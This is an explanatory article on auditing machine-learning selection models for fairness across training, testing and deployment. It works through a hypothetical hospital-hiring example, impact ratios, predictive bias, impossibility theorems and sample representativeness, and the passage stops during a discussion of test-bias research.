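# Checking a machine-learning selection model for fairness at each stage: training, testing and deployment

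## What a selection model is and what an audit asks at each stage

A selection model is a statistical model that scores people so that an organisation can select some of them in a high-stakes decision. Employers use such models to rank job applicants, lenders to decide who gets credit, universities to sort applications and welfare agencies to pick cases for investigation. In hiring, the familiar forms are résumé screeners and automatically scored interviews. Software derives the scoring rule from records of people whose results the organisation already knows, using methods called machine learning.

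A fairness audit gathers evidence on whether a model disadvantages particular groups, such as women or an ethnic minority, and on where the disadvantage comes from. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Assessing AI* (2025) points out that people often use the terms auditing, impact assessment, red-teaming and evaluation interchangeably. A vendor that says its product was audited may therefore mean anything from a single spreadsheet calculation to months of work inside the company's systems.

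### How a developer builds the model

In this imaginary example, a hospital group wants help choosing laboratory technicians. It has records on 1,000 technicians it has employed. Each record contains a supervisor's performance rating from 1 to 5, along with the technician's score out of 100 on a practical test and years of experience when hired. The rating is the outcome label, the recorded result that the model will predict. Practitioners also call the label the ground truth, although here it is a supervisor's opinion. The test score and years of experience are predictors, the information the model uses to compute its score.

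The developer does not use all 1,000 people for the same purpose. Suresh and Guttag (2019, revised 2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, illustrate the usual practice with a loan model: 600 people for training, 100 for validation and 300 for testing. In the hospital case the 600 are the training sample, and on them the software fits a rule such as

predicted rating = a + b × test score + c × years of experience.

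Fitting means finding the values of a, b and c that make the mean squared error as small as possible. That error is the average, over the 600 people, of (actual rating − predicted rating)². Suppose the result is a = 1.0, b = 0.03 and c = 0.1. An applicant with 70 points and four years of experience then gets 1.0 + 2.1 + 0.4 = 3.5, and one with 60 points and five years gets 3.3. Commercial models may use hundreds of predictors and a much more complicated formula, but they are fitted on the same principle. The calculation uses the technicians' ratings whether or not they were deserved, so if supervisors marked women down for equal work, the software would fit the model to those low ratings like any others.

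The developer will usually fit several versions, compare them on the 100 validation cases and keep the best. The developer then tests that version on the 300 people in the test sample. A flexible rule can pick up accidental patterns among the people it was fitted to, so its accuracy on them can overstate its accuracy on others. Suresh and Guttag stress that the developer should not use the test data until the model is final, because otherwise the result no longer shows how the model performs on unseen people.

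Somebody has to set a cut-off before the hospital can use the scores to decide whom to interview. With a cut-off of 3.4, it interviews the first applicant and turns away the second, while at 3.2 it interviews both. Raising the cut-off produces more false negatives (rejected people who would have done the job well), and lowering it produces more false positives (accepted people who do it badly). In Suresh and Guttag's loan example, the applicants worry about false negatives and the lender about false positives, and there is no purely technical way to settle whose worry matters more. Finally, a recruiter looks at the score, perhaps alongside a letter and an interview, and decides whether to hire the applicant.

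### Four stages, and why the work loops back

*Whither Bias Goes, I Will Go* (Hickman et al., 2024), a review later published in the *Journal of Applied Psychology*, divides this work into four stages: generating the training data, training the model, testing it and deploying it.

Generating the training data covers everything that produced the file of 1,000 technicians, including whom the hospitals hired, how supervisors rated them and which facts about them someone recorded. Training fits a rule to that file. Testing applies the rule to people whose outcomes are known but whose data were not used to fit it. Deployment starts when scores affect real applicants, who make up the deployment population, and it covers what recruiters do as well as what the software does. The cut-off falls between testing and deployment, since a developer may propose one and the employer can change it at any time.

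An audit keeps the stages apart because the same symptom can have different causes, and a remedy aimed at the wrong stage does nothing. Suresh and Guttag tell a story of two colleagues at a hospital. A medical researcher finds that her model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She adds records of women who had heart attacks and retrains the model, and it improves. Her co-worker, who is hiring lab technicians, finds that his model rarely rates women as suitable. He also adds many more examples of women, but nothing changes. Her model had lacked data on women, whereas his had enough but used as its label the ratings of people who already disfavoured women, so more ratings from the same source only repeated the pattern.

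Tracing a harm to the stage that caused it is hard. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise with 37 students who had all taken at least one machine-learning course. After a 45-minute lecture on how design choices at each stage can cause harm, groups of students picked a domain and tried to trace a harm to its source. Several groups blamed "biased data" and proposed collecting more data. A group working on child welfare blamed harm to Black communities on the tool's having only three racial categories (White, Black and Other), although no plausible mechanism connects the two. One short exercise with one class is weak evidence of how professionals perform, but Black and colleagues report that the results fit their experience with practitioners in public policy.

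Developers also often repeat stages. After a bad result in testing, the developer goes back to the training objective or the labels. Black and colleagues describe the process as a repeated search in which developers look for choices that could have caused the unwanted behaviour, try alternatives, evaluate again, and keep checking after deployment. Each repetition weakens the evidence from testing. If the hospital's developer adjusts the model five times after looking at the same 300 test cases, those cases have in effect begun to serve as training data.

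Decisions made with a model also create a slower feedback loop. Suresh and Guttag call the process "naturally cyclic" because these decisions change the conditions in which the next round of data is collected. The technicians the hospital hires this year will provide ratings for the next version of the model. Because rejected applicants will have no ratings, the data won't show which of them were rejected by mistake.

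### Fifteen questions

Hickman and colleagues based their scheme on a systematic review, a literature review with a declared search procedure. They narrowed 3,321 search hits to 328 articles from organisational research, computer science and data science, and considered the findings alongside US and European legal requirements for personnel selection. They list four questions for each of the first three stages and three for deployment, and describe them as "representative considerations". The list is not a validated instrument, and satisfactory answers to all fifteen questions would not certify a model as fair.

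The table below uses the review's stages and divides fifteen questions among them as the review does. The questions are a working version drawn from the wider literature on harms and checklists, not copied from the review's list.

| Stage | Question | What an auditor needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| Generating the training data | 1. Does the training sample resemble the people the model will score? | How people entered the data, and who is missing |
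| | 2. Does the outcome label capture real performance, equally well for every group? | How raters or records produced the label |
| | 3. Are the predictors relevant to the job and equally accurate for every group? | Definitions of the predictors and evidence for them |
| | 4. Do groups already differ in average outcomes or predictors, and why? | Training data with group membership recorded |
| Training the model | 5. Does the model use group membership, openly or through separate rules for each group? | The model's inputs and structure |
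| | 6. Do any predictors act as proxies, carrying information about group membership without naming it? | Predictors alongside group membership |
| | 7. Does the training objective reward accuracy alone, or small group differences as well? | The objective and the versions the developer rejected |
| | 8. Does a single rule suit every group? | Errors by group during fitting |
| Testing the model | 9. Does the test sample resemble future applicants? | How the developer assembled it |
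| | 10. Is it a lagged test sample, collected after the training data? | Dates of collection |
| | 11. Do scores systematically over- or under-predict the outcome for any group? | Scores and outcomes by group |
| | 12. At the planned cut-off, does the model select one group at a substantially lower rate? | Scores by group, and the cut-off |
| Deploying the model | 13. Are the applicants and the job still like those in the test? | Current applicants' data and job descriptions |
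| | 14. Do the scores remain accurate, and equally so for each group? | Later outcomes of the people selected |
| | 15. Do the people who receive the scores use them consistently? | Records of final decisions, including overrides |

Answering several of these questions requires data on group membership, which an employer may not hold or may be reluctant to use. Questions 11 and 12 involve different ideas of fairness, which can conflict. The answer to one question may also depend on the answer to another. For example, if the hospital's ratings undervalue women, the audit may find no problem on question 11 because the model accurately predicts those unfair ratings.

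### Where lists of this kind come from

One approach to auditing comes from psychology. *Auditing the AI Auditors* (Landers and Behrend, 2023) applies more than a century of research on measuring people to evaluating predictive models. Its framework has twelve components in three categories. The first covers how the model is made, its processing and its predictions. The second covers how an organisation uses the model, whom the decisions affect and why. The third covers matters that apply throughout: cultural context, respect for the people affected, and the scientific integrity of the research vendors use to support their claims. Scientific integrity does not fit neatly into a four-stage scheme, but it matters to a buyer who relies on a vendor's validation study.

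Suresh and Guttag, who come from computer science, classify sources of harm by where they arise. Three of their seven sources are in the data. Historical bias is present even in perfectly measured data if the world the data describe is unjust. Representation bias arises when the sample includes too few members of some group, and measurement bias when a label or predictor is a worse measure for some people than for others. Two more sources arise in training. Aggregation bias comes from applying one rule to groups that need different ones, and learning bias from an objective that widens gaps in performance. Evaluation bias comes from unsuitable test data or metrics, and deployment bias from a mismatch between the problem a model was built for and its actual use. The first version of their paper, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, listed six sources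 and did not include learning bias.

They decline to turn any of this into a checklist of remedies because a checklist might imply that a complete and general set of solutions exists. This caution seems right for remedies, but it applies less to a list of questions, which can direct attention to problems without implying that every problem has a solution. Auditors can still end up answering such a list by rote.

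In *A Seven-Layer Model for Standardising AI Fairness Assessment*, Agarwal and Agarwal (2022) borrow the idea of layers from a standard model of data communication and attach numbered checks to the steps of building a system. The first layer covers requirements, context and purpose, and has twelve checks to complete before anyone works with data. These cover, among other things, how the organisation handles the problem now, what the alternatives are, and how it decided how much bias to tolerate. Black and colleagues also start with whether a model is viable at all and how to formulate the problem.

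The four stages have a gap because they start with the training data, after earlier decisions have been made. Tech Policy Press' *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* argues that an audit which begins after an institution has chosen its objective may certify an unequal policy. Question 2 partly answers this objection, since choosing the outcome label makes the objective concrete. But it doesn't cover whether the hospital should rank technicians by machine at all, or whether its old way of hiring was any fairer.

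### Who audits, and with what access

The right-hand column of the table is hard to fill in because usually no one person can see everything. The European Data Protection Board's *AI Auditing Checklist* (2024) separates training, operation and the impact of decisions, with the system's later evolution as a possible fourth stage, and notes that different organisations may be responsible for each.

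Suppose the hospital buys its model from a vendor. The vendor's staff can inspect the training data, the objective and the discarded versions, so they are well placed to answer questions 1 to 8, but they may never learn what the hospital's recruiters do with the scores. The hospital has the applicants, the decisions and eventually the new technicians' ratings, but it depends on the vendor for information about the earlier stages. Hickman and colleagues note that vendors can be unwilling to share this information with buyers.

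Outsiders often have less than either. In *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*, auditors have only query access, which means they submit inputs to a hiring tool and study the scores it returns. This can reveal whether scores are stable when they should be, but not who was in the training sample. According to *Auditing AI*, an essay on how much access an audit needs, a description of the training procedure is unlikely on its own to reveal much about the resulting model. Some outside researchers have had even less to work with. Raghavan and colleagues, for example, studied the public claims that vendors made about bias in 18 hiring assessments.

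Auditors who are more independent of a company tend to get less access. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock and colleagues, 2023) catalogues 438 people and 189 organisations that carry out algorithmic audits or do closely related work. It distinguishes first-party auditors, who work for the company being audited, from second-party auditors, whom the company hires, and third-party auditors, who have no contract with it. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the study reports that both second- and third-party auditors struggle to get full access. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji and colleagues, 2022) observes that legislative proposals tend to rely on audits that the targeted company commissions, pays for and controls. According to *Meaningful Standards for Auditing High-Stakes Artificial Intelligence* (Erdman, 2022), Landers and Behrend want internal auditors during development and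 independent ones afterwards.

Outside investigators can run out of time even when a company cooperates. In 2020 the American lender Upstart, the civil rights organisation NAACP and the law firm Relman Colfax agreed to an investigation of racial discrimination in Upstart's lending model. Black and colleagues recount that the investigators found a legally relevant gap in selection rates between Black and white applicants. The investigators then built and tested versions of the model with different combinations of predictors. They found one that had a smaller gap but was less accurate, but Upstart had updated its model before they finished.

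## Group differences, bias and unfairness

Investigators who examined Upstart's lending model found a gap in selection rates between Black and white applicants. Many people would call that gap bias. A psychologist who validates employment tests would call it a group difference and ask for more evidence before calling it bias. Someone else might think the gap unfair whatever that evidence showed. These people may misunderstand one another even if they agree on every number.

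A group difference is a gap between groups in average scores or outcomes, whatever its cause. If men applying to the hospital average 66 points on the practical test and women average 62, that is a group difference. Anyone with the scores and a record of applicants' sex can calculate it.

In psychological testing, bias means systematic error that affects groups differently. Measurement bias, one of Suresh and Guttag's seven sources of harm, would arise if the practical test's instructions contained idioms that confused people who learned English late, so that their scores understated their skill. Predictive bias is systematic over- or under-prediction of the outcome for one group. An auditor needs both scores and later outcomes to detect it.

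Unfairness is a moral or legal judgement about how an organisation treats people. That judgement requires a standard as well as data, because no calculation can determine how applicants should be treated.

Official language can confuse group differences with bias. New York City requires an annual "bias audit" of automated hiring tools. The required calculation compares average scores or selection rates between groups. Hickman and colleagues point out in *Whither Bias Goes, I Will Go* that this is a test for group differences, and that calling it a "bias audit" conflicts with professional usage in psychology.

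### Can an accurate difference be unfair?

Two American professional documents, the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* and the *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures*, reject equal group outcomes as a definition of fairness because applicants from different groups may differ in average qualifications. For example, the hospital might attract men mainly from a college with a strong laboratory course and women from a wider pool. A sound test would then show a gap, so the absence of one would be suspect. The *Principles*, as Hickman and colleagues quote them, state that outcome differences "do not indicate bias" but should prompt closer scrutiny for it.

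The opposing view is that historical bias can make even an accurate model unfair. Its supporters distinguish a fair contest from a fair chance to prepare for it. Children from poor American households generally attend less well-funded schools. A test taken at twenty-five may measure the resulting skills without error, but if an employer selects on it, people who score lower because of their schooling also miss out on the job. A model trained on the results repeats the pattern.

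The two sides are partly answering different questions. A defender of the test can agree that the schools are unjust and still deny that anything is wrong with the test, while a critic can accept the test and still object to how the employer uses it. Their real disagreement is about how far an employer is responsible for disadvantages it did not create, which is not a statistical matter. The psychometric question is still worth answering, even for someone who takes the critic's side, because the answer affects what the hospital should do. If the test is faulty, the hospital should repair it, but if it is accurate, the hospital would instead have to change how it recruits, trains or weighs its criteria.

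### Measuring a gap

The impact ratio describes a gap in decisions:

impact ratio = selection rate of one group ÷ selection rate of the group selected most often

If the hospital interviews 30 of 100 men and 21 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.21 ÷ 0.30 = 0.70. The usual warning threshold of 0.80 comes from guidelines that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission published in 1978. Under this "four-fifths rule", federal enforcement agencies will generally regard a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 2024). The agency has since moved to withdraw its guidelines, though the ratio is a useful description with or without the rule. The National Law Review reports that final action is projected for November 2026 and that it would take effect in January 2027, but no final rule had appeared at the time of its article. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports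 that the proposal went to the White House for review.

The four-fifths rule is a crude test, and its own wording allows for this. Suppose 20 men and 10 women apply to a hospital, which interviews six of the men and two of the women. The ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.67, but interviewing one more woman would raise it to 1.00. With 10,000 applicants in each group and selection rates of 50% and 45%, the ratio is 0.90, well above the 0.80 threshold, yet the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Under the guidelines, a ratio below 0.80 may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, and a ratio above 0.80 may count if the difference is both statistically and practically significant. The guidelines also allow for unusual applicant pools. For example, a hospital that campaigns to attract women may draw in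 more who are not yet qualified, which would lower its ratio.

For a gap in scores, the usual measure is the standardised difference:

d = (mean of group A − mean of group B) ÷ standard deviation within the groups

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their mean. If it is 8 points on the practical test, the 4-point gap between 66 and 62 gives d = 0.5.

With scores that follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution, d and the cut-off together determine the impact ratio. Suppose the hospital sets the cut-off so that it selects 30% of group A. The top 30% of a normal distribution begins 0.52 standard deviations above the mean. Group B's mean lies 0.5 lower, so the same cut-off is 1.02 standard deviations above it, and only about 15% of group B score that high. The impact ratio is about 0.51. Other cut-offs give very different ratios for the same scores:

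| Share of group A selected | Share of group B selected, d = 0.5 | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78% | 0.87 |
| 70% | 51% | 0.73 |
| 30% | 15% | 0.51 |
| 10% | 4% | 0.37 |

With this model, an employer would pass the four-fifths rule if it rejected only a few applicants but fail badly if it selected only a few. The hospital would need a d of about 0.18 or less to reach an impact ratio of 0.80 while selecting 30% of group A. A vendor's impact ratio is therefore of little use to a buyer who plans a different cut-off, and an auditor should ask for d as well.

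A model can also raise d without changing either group's average. Hickman and colleagues point out that a model's scores may vary less than the ratings it was trained on. If the average ratings of two groups differ by 0.2 points and the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8, d is 0.25. If the model reproduces both averages but its scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, d doubles to 0.5.

### Measuring errors

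Impact ratios and standardised differences don't measure whether the decisions were right. To check that, an auditor has to compare the decisions with outcomes. Suppose 100 people apply from each group, and the hospital could know that 50 in group A and 20 in group B would do the job well. These shares are the base rates. The model selects 50 people from group A, 40 of whom would do well, and 20 from group B, 16 of whom would do well.

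| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | selected ÷ all applicants | 50% | 20% |
| True positive rate | good workers selected ÷ all good workers | 40/50 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% |
| False negative rate | good workers rejected ÷ all good workers | 10/50 = 20% | 4/20 = 20% |
| False positive rate | poor workers selected ÷ all poor workers | 10/50 = 20% | 4/80 = 5% |
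| Positive predictive value | good workers selected ÷ all selected | 40/50 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% |
| Accuracy | correct decisions ÷ all decisions | 80/100 = 80% | 92/100 = 92% |

Each row can serve as a definition of fairness if its values must be equal across groups. Statistical parity requires equal selection rates, and this model fails it with an impact ratio of 0.40. The model satisfies predictive parity, which requires equal positive predictive values. It fails error rate balance, which requires both the false positive and the false negative rates to match, because good workers are equally likely to be selected in either group but poor workers are four times as likely to be selected if they are in group A.

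A false positive can help or harm the person, depending on how the model is used. In hiring, an unsuitable applicant benefits from being selected. When a welfare agency uses a model to choose cases for investigation, a false positive leads it to investigate someone who did nothing wrong.

Calibration applies to scores before anyone sets a cut-off. A model is calibrated across groups if people with the same score have the same chance of success regardless of group. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, warns that a calibrated score can still fail predictive parity. Suppose everyone above the cut-off scores either 0.6 or 0.9, and these numbers are their true chances of success. If group A's selected applicants divide evenly between the two scores, 75% of them will succeed. If four-fifths of group B's selected applicants score 0.6, only 66% will. The two figures differ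 only because the groups have different mixtures of scores above the cut-off.

When the outcome is a rating on a scale, auditors can compare groups on the correlation between predicted and actual ratings, or on the average size of the errors. Some measures account for a legitimate factor. Conditional statistical parity, for example, requires equal selection rates across groups among people with equal job performance.

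Other fairness measures apply to individuals. Consistency is the share of the applicants most similar to a given person who received the same decision as that person, so the auditor has to define "similar". A score is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group, with everything that group membership influenced changed too. *Whither Bias Goes, I Will Go* cites a view that this is impossible to test because nobody can list all those influences.

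### Predictive bias, and the cost of shrinking a gap

The psychologist T. Anne Cleary gave the standard account of predictive bias in 1968. In its simplest form, a model is free of it if

average of (predicted outcome − actual outcome) = 0 in every group

If the hospital's model predicts an average rating of 3.4 for women who go on to earn 3.6, it under-predicts their performance by 0.2. A careful auditor also checks the errors at different score levels, because over-prediction among high scorers can cancel under-prediction among low scorers and produce an average error of zero. For yes-or-no outcomes, the equivalent check is calibration. Chouldechova notes that the testing literature treats calibration as freedom from predictive bias.

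The outcome in this formula has to be the one the employer cares about. A model trained to imitate interviewers' ratings may match those ratings equally well for every group but still mispredict job performance for one group.

An effect size called d_Mod expresses predictive bias in standard deviations of performance. The simplest approximation, which Hickman and colleagues take from earlier work by other psychologists, is

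d_Mod ≈ d_Y − r·d_X

Here d_Y is the standardised difference in performance, d_X the standardised difference in scores, and r the correlation between scores and performance in group A. The formula follows from applying group A's prediction line to group B. An average member of group B scores d_X below group A's mean, so the line predicts performance r·d_X below group A's mean, while actual performance is d_Y below it. The average error is therefore d_Y − r·d_X, and a positive value means the model over-predicts group B's performance.

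If d_Y = 0.3, r = 0.3 and d_X = 1.0, then d_Mod = 0.3 − 0.3 × 1.0 = 0, and there is no predictive bias. If the developer then halves the score gap to d_X = 0.5 and r stays the same, d_Mod rises to 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, so reducing the group difference has made the model over-predict group B's performance by 0.15 standard deviations.

This example starts with groups that differ by only 0.3 in performance but by 1.0 in test scores. The test is unbiased because of this mismatch, since a weak predictor can predict both groups' average performance correctly only if the gap in scores is larger than the gap in performance. If the hospital uses this test to select 30% of group A, it selects only about 6% of group B. If it could select on performance itself, again taking the top 30% of group A, it would take about 20% of group B.

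Robert Thorndike's "constant ratio" definition of fair selection addresses this gap. It requires groups' selection rates to be proportional to their success rates, so the ratio here should be 30 to 20. The unbiased test misses this ratio by a wide margin. After the developer halves d_X, the hospital selects about 15% of group B, which is closer to Thorndike's standard but further from Cleary's.

The conflict is less rigid if the test's validity (r) and the performance gap (d_Y) can change. With r = 0.6, a score gap of 0.5 produces no predictive bias, so a more valid test can narrow the score gap without introducing bias. The measured performance gap may also be wrong. If supervisors' ratings exaggerate it and the true d_Y is 0.15, the original test under-predicted group B's performance by 0.15 and the altered test is unbiased. Hickman and colleagues suspect that most organisations forced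 to choose will reduce adverse impact and accept predictive bias, since no statute deals with the latter.

### Why the criteria cannot all hold

In the table of error rates, the two groups had equal predictive values and equal true positive rates but unequal false positive rates. A developer might hope to repair this with a better model. Chouldechova shows why that generally fails, using an identity that holds for any yes-or-no classification. With p for the base rate, PPV for positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates,

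FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If PPV and FNR are the same in two groups, only the first term on the right can differ between them. When the base rates differ, the false positive rates must therefore differ too, unless PPV is exactly 1, in which case nobody is selected wrongly and the false positive rate is zero in both groups. In the example, the first term is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B, which is why their false positive rates are 20% and 5%. The hospital could raise group B's false positive rate to 20% by selecting 12 more of its poor workers, but then only half of group B's selected applicants would do well, compared with 80% of group A's.

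The identity explains a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated Black people high risk at nearly twice the rate for white people. Northpointe, the company that made the tool, replied that a high-risk rating was equally predictive for both groups. Chouldechova analysed 6,150 Broward County defendants in ProPublica's data and found both claims correct at the disputed cut-offs. The recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. At those rates, the identity implies that if both groups had equal predictive values and equal false negative rates, the false positive rate would be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual gap was wider, partly because Black defendants had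 a lower false negative rate.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that represent probabilities. Their proof uses three conditions. Calibration within groups means that, in each group, the share of people who turn out well matches their score, so 70% of those with a score of 0.7 turn out well. Balance for the positive class means that people who turn out well have the same average score in both groups. Balance for the negative class means the same for people who turn out badly. Applied to the hospital example, the proof is as follows.

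1. Take a group of N applicants, μ of whom would be good workers. By calibration, the scores at each level add up to the number of good workers at that level, so the whole group's scores add up to μ.
2. Let x be the average score of poor workers and y the average score of good workers. By the two balance conditions, x and y are the same in both groups.
3. The group's total score is also (N − μ)x + μy. Therefore (N − μ)x + μy = μ.
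4. Dividing by N and writing p for the base rate μ ÷ N gives (1 − p)x = p(1 − y).
5. With a base rate of 50%, this requires x = 1 − y. With a base rate of 20%, it requires x = (1 − y) ÷ 4. Both can be true only if x = 0 and y = 1.

The last line describes perfect prediction, where every good worker scores 1 and every poor worker scores 0. The only other exception is when the groups have equal base rates, which makes the two equations identical. Even then, a developer can satisfy all three conditions by giving everybody the same score, so meeting them does not guarantee a useful model.

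Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a model can satisfy the three conditions even approximately only if the groups have approximately equal base rates or prediction is approximately perfect. The result applies to any method of producing scores, including a panel of human interviewers. When base rates are unequal, statistical parity is also incompatible with calibration, and with the two balance conditions taken together.

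There are serious arguments for both calibration and balance. Without calibration, the same score means different things for different groups, so a recruiter has a reason to treat applicants with equal scores differently by group. Without balance, people who would behave identically get systematically different scores. Kleinberg and colleagues decline to say which condition should take priority. Chouldechova examines how a violation affects people, using a simple sentencing rule that gives low-risk defendants the minimum penalty and high-risk defendants the maximum. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference in average penalty between groups equals the range of penalties multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With penalties of one to three years and a 20-percentage-point gap, that is 0.4 years. The same gap has quite a different meaning where a high-risk score brings help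 instead of punishment. Chouldechova therefore treats fairness as a social and ethical concept, which a statistical criterion cannot replace.

The theorems also take the recorded outcomes as given. Chouldechova's 51% and 39% are recorded rates, and the hospital's base rates would come from supervisors' ratings. The proofs can't show whether such records are biased. If they are, the bias may cause part of the conflict, and correcting the records could reduce it.

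### Why equal performance is an unreliable sign

Auditors commonly calculate a model's accuracy or error rates separately for each group, which is called disaggregated evaluation, and treat a gap as a warning. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) argues that equal performance is an unreliable measure of fairness, because even the best possible model will generally perform differently across groups that differ in their characteristics. The best possible model here is one that has unlimited representative data and gives each person's true chance of the outcome given the available information.

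This can happen even when base rates are equal. Suppose that in both groups, 10% of low scorers on a test, 50% of middle scorers and 90% of high scorers would succeed in the job. Group A has 45 low, 10 middle and 45 high scorers, and group B has 10, 80 and 10. Half of each group would succeed. The most accurate decisions possible from these scores are right for 86% of group A but only 58% of group B, because most of group B are middle scorers, who are as likely to fail as to succeed. The model has no error that a developer could correct, although the hospital might look for a test that better distinguishes the middle scorers who would succeed from those who would not.

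Pfohl and colleagues use causal diagrams to work out when to expect such gaps. In some settings the groups differ in their predictors, but people with the same predictors have the same chance of success whichever group they belong to, as in the example above. In others the groups differ in their base rates, but good workers have the same distribution of predictors in both groups, and so do poor workers. In a third kind of setting, the relationship between predictors and outcome differs between groups. Optimal prediction does not guarantee equal performance on every measure in any of the settings they study. It guarantees equal true and false positive rates only in the second kind of setting, and only if the model does not use group membership.

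They propose that auditors state their causal assumptions and add what they call controlled evaluation. The auditor chooses a control variable, such as the predictors, the outcome or the model's score, and reweights the whole population so that it has the same distribution of that variable as the group in question. The statistic is

T = performance in the group − performance in the reweighted population

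In the example, reweighting everyone to match group B's mix of test scores (10% low, 80% middle and 10% high) gives an accuracy of 58%. Group B's own accuracy is also 58%, so T is zero and the mix of test scores explains the entire gap. Controlling for the predictors in this way tests whether group membership helps predict the outcome once a group-blind model's predictors are known. Controlling for the model's score instead tests whether people with the same score have the same chance of success in every group.

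The team tried the method on simulated data and on US Census Bureau survey data, divided by race and ethnicity. The simulation results generally matched the theory. In the survey data, the predictors explained much of the difference in performance between groups when a model predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000. They generally did not explain the difference when a model predicted enrolment in public health insurance. Adding race and ethnicity to the insurance model improved its predictions for nearly every group.

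The method has a serious weakness for hiring audits. As Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge, a group-blind model can produce a T of zero after controlling for the predictors, however bad the model is. If a developer had so few middle scorers to learn from that the model gets them badly wrong, and most of group B are middle scorers, the check will make group B's poor results look like an effect of its mix of scores. A model fitted to 600 technicians may be far from the best possible one, so an auditor could not rule this out. A poorly fitted model with severe fairness problems can also pass the test that controls for the model's score. Pfohl and colleagues therefore recommend using controlled evaluation alongside the ordinary comparison of groups, and choosing the control variables from knowledge of the domain.

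They also assume, for most of the analysis, that the outcomes are recorded without bias and that predicting them accurately for every group serves fairness. When the data leave out some kinds of people, both the ordinary comparison and the controlled one may be invalid unless the auditor knows how the selection worked. The hospital's file has this problem because it contains only technicians who were hired.

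## Whether the training sample represents future applicants

The hospital's file contains only technicians it hired, but its model will score everyone who applies. Auditors use "representative" in several senses, so whether this makes the training sample unrepresentative depends on which one they mean.

Strictly, a training sample represents the deployment population if both have the same joint distribution of group membership, predictors and outcomes. Every combination of these, such as women with 70 points on the practical test, four years' experience and a rating of 4, would then make up the same share of both, apart from chance differences. Nobody can check this before hiring, because applicants have no ratings yet. Auditors therefore check narrower properties, and a sample can have one of them without the others. Suppose a small ethnic minority makes up 5% of the hospital's 600 training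 cases.

| Meaning of "representative" | The hospital's sample | The applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Same proportions | 5% from the minority | 5% from the minority |
| Enough people in every group | 30 people from the minority | – |
| Same range of ability | Test scores from 60 to 95 | Test scores from 30 to 95 |
| Same jobs and seniority | Mostly senior staff in research laboratories | Juniors applying for routine testing |

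This sample has the right proportions but fails the other three checks. If the hospital added records of 540 more minority technicians, it would have plenty of people in each group but the wrong proportions.

Thirty people are too few to learn much from. If the test correlates 0.3 with performance among them, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.60, so the test could be either worthless or excellent for this group. The same correlation among the other 570 technicians has an interval of 0.22 to 0.37.

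An auditor also has to decide whom the sample should represent. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) calls this group the reference population and argues that it should at least include the people the model will score. Sometimes there is a case for a broader group. If women have learned not to apply to a firm because it rarely hires them, a training sample that matches its applicants will contain few women, and the match will hide the problem. The firm could instead compare its sample with everyone who applies for similar jobs in the area.

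### When imbalance harms a group

According to *Whither Bias Goes, I Will Go*, an imbalance between groups in the training sample is a concern if the relationship between predictors and outcome differs between those groups. A group's small share of the sample does not in itself make the model worse for that group.

Suppose groups A and B have the same average test score, the same average performance and the same variances, with everything measured in standard deviations. One extra unit on the test goes with 0.5 units more performance in group A but only 0.1 in group B. A fitted slope is the covariance of test and performance divided by the variance of the test. Because the groups have equal means and variances, the slope for the pooled sample is simply a weighted average:

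pooled slope = (share of A × 0.5) + (share of B × 0.1)

If group A makes up 90% of the sample, the slope is 0.45 + 0.01 = 0.46. If the two groups are the same size, the slope is 0.30, which fits neither group.

| Sample | Slope | Error for someone in A, one unit above average | Error for someone in B, one unit above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% A, 10% B | 0.46 | Under-predicts by 0.04 | Over-predicts by 0.36 |
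| 50% A, 50% B | 0.30 | Under-predicts by 0.20 | Over-predicts by 0.20 |

Balancing the sample makes the errors equal in size, largely by making predictions worse for group A. If 90% of applicants also come from group A, the average squared error caused by using the wrong slope rises from 0.014 to 0.040. Cleary's simplest test for predictive bias would not detect any of this, because errors above and below the average cancel out in both groups, whichever sample the developer uses.

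If the slope were 0.5 in both groups, training on any mixture of them would also give a slope of 0.5, and the model would work well for group B even if the developer had data on very few of its members. Having little data is harmful when group B's slope differs and the developer has too few people to detect the difference.

### Do slopes differ in practice?

Personnel psychologists have traditionally held that prediction lines seldom differ between groups. Cleary's 1968 study covered three colleges, and a 1971 study covered thirteen. Most of the older studies found little predictive bias, and the bias they did find was in the intercept (the height of the prediction line), not the slope. The tests tended to over-predict Black students' performance. If these findings hold for hiring, an unbalanced sample should rarely matter much.

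Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce, in *Revival of Test Bias Research in Preemployment Testing*, questioned the statistical method behind this conclusion. They simulated more than three million combinations of conditions, varying sample size, the minority's share of the sample and the reliability of the measures. They found that the standard procedure was likely to miss real differences in slope and to report intercept differences in the minority's favour where none existed.

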